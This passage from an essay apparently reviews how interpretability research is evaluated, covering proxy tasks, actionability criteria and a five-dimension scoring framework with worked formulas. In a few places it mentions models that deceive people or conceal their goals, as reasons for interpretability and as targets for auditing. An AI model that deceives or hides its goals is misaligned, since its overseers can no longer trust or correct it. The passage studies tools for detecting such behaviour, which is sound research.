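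Judging methods by task scores may also lead researchers to neglect understanding. Prompting won the steering comparison in *AxBench*, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model. It won partly because developers train models to follow instructions, which is why Jørgensen and Hansen say the comparison can seem unfair. People want interpretability most when a model might not cooperate, so researchers who choose methods by their scores on cooperative models may abandon the ones they will need for deceptive models.

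Lee and colleagues add that two models can behave identically while one relies on sound reasoning and the other on a brittle shortcut. Scoring their behaviour would not distinguish them. Lee and colleagues also describe a refusal feature that researchers found using chat data, but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence about when a feature will keep working.

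DeepMind's best answer is that its proxy tasks can test understanding. Someone who claims to know why a model deceives people could predict the smallest change to a prompt that would stop the deception, then try it. This is very close to the standard of falsifiable predictions that Olah and colleagues set for circuits in 2020. On this reading, the disagreement is more about whether each project must also explain how it will help make future AI safe than about whether to test claims. The worry about cooperative models is then a reason to choose harder tasks, such as auditing a model that conceals its goal, rather than to do without tasks.

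### Insights that lead to actions

Orgad and colleagues want a broader test of usefulness than DeepMind's, one that counts better performance and better human decisions as well as safety. They call interpretability work actionable if, outside interpretability research, its insights guide decisions that people would not have made otherwise. They rate such work on how precisely it specifies an action (concreteness) and how well someone has tested the action (validation).

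For methods that change a model's output, they ask researchers to compare interpretability methods with prompting and further training, not only with each other. An intervention should also work across different models and settings, and leave unrelated abilities intact. For explanations that people use, they ask whether the explanations improve decisions. Testing this usually requires an experiment with people. For policy, they ask whether a method makes regulation or auditing feasible at a lower cost.

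They say they share Doshi-Velez and Kim's concern that research without clear criteria may reward methods that are merely appealing, but differ in focusing evaluation on the specific interventions and decisions that an insight makes possible. For explanations given to doctors or loan officers, this differs little from application-grounded evaluation, which already measures the quality of people's work. Their approach mainly adds the case of a developer who uses an insight to choose training data, edit a model or redesign it. Researchers can measure those results on the model itself, as Anthropic did.

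To meet the requirement that people "would not have" otherwise acted as they did, a study needs a comparison. Orgad and colleagues don't always apply this requirement strictly. They list the experiment with AlphaZero's chess concepts among their examples of high concreteness and high validation, although it had no comparison group.

They call exploratory work essential and do not demand that every project produce an action at once, but their criterion would still change what gets rewarded. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found the work insufficiently actionable.

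### Five dimensions and a human test

Barez and colleagues proposed a common framework for judging mechanistic interpretability on five dimensions at once. They argue that without one, researchers use incompatible measures, pick favourable examples and leave out simple baselines.

| Dimension | What researchers check |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match what happens when someone changes the components |
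| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified components account for |
| Stability | Whether the finding survives new random seeds, settings and paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour |
| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation |

The formulas make claims easier to compare, though they can still mislead. For example, necessity is

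1 − (performance with the components disabled ÷ normal performance)

The name mover heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit would score only 0.05, because backup heads take over when researchers disable the name mover heads. A reader who looked only at this score would conclude that the name mover heads hardly matter.

Specificity is the size of a component's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on all the behaviours tested. If disabling a circuit changes the target score by 3 and two other scores by 0.5 each, its specificity is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Specificity depends on which other behaviours the researchers include, and they can raise it by choosing ones the circuit is unlikely to affect.

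The human dimension contains two measures that Doshi-Velez and Kim would recognise:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction | explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

debugging utility = P(error fixed | explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation)

Explanation utility is forward simulation with a control group. Debugging utility is closer to the 2017 argument because it measures whether an explanation helps people deal with a model's mistakes. Suppose 31 of 50 engineers can repair a faulty model when given an explanation, and 22 of another 50 can repair it without one. The debugging utility is then 0.62 − 0.44 = 0.18.

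That would be a valuable gain, but the margin of error is about 0.19, so the explanation might have had no effect. Halving the margin would take about 200 engineers in each group. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that human studies are a slow and expensive bottleneck. They also point out that an explanation that is clear to interpretability researchers may be opaque to specialists in other fields, so the choice of participants matters as much as their number.

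Their general protocol asks researchers to report all five dimensions, including unfavourable results, and recommends user studies for the human one. But their priorities for particular methods are weaker on human interpretability. For circuit discovery, they list descriptions of the circuit and the trade-off between its sparsity and how much variance it explains. Researchers can produce both without asking anyone to use the circuit. For sparse autoencoders, they list agreement between different annotators' descriptions of a feature. The annotators may be people or language models, and they can agree on a description that doesn't help anyone predict or repair the model.
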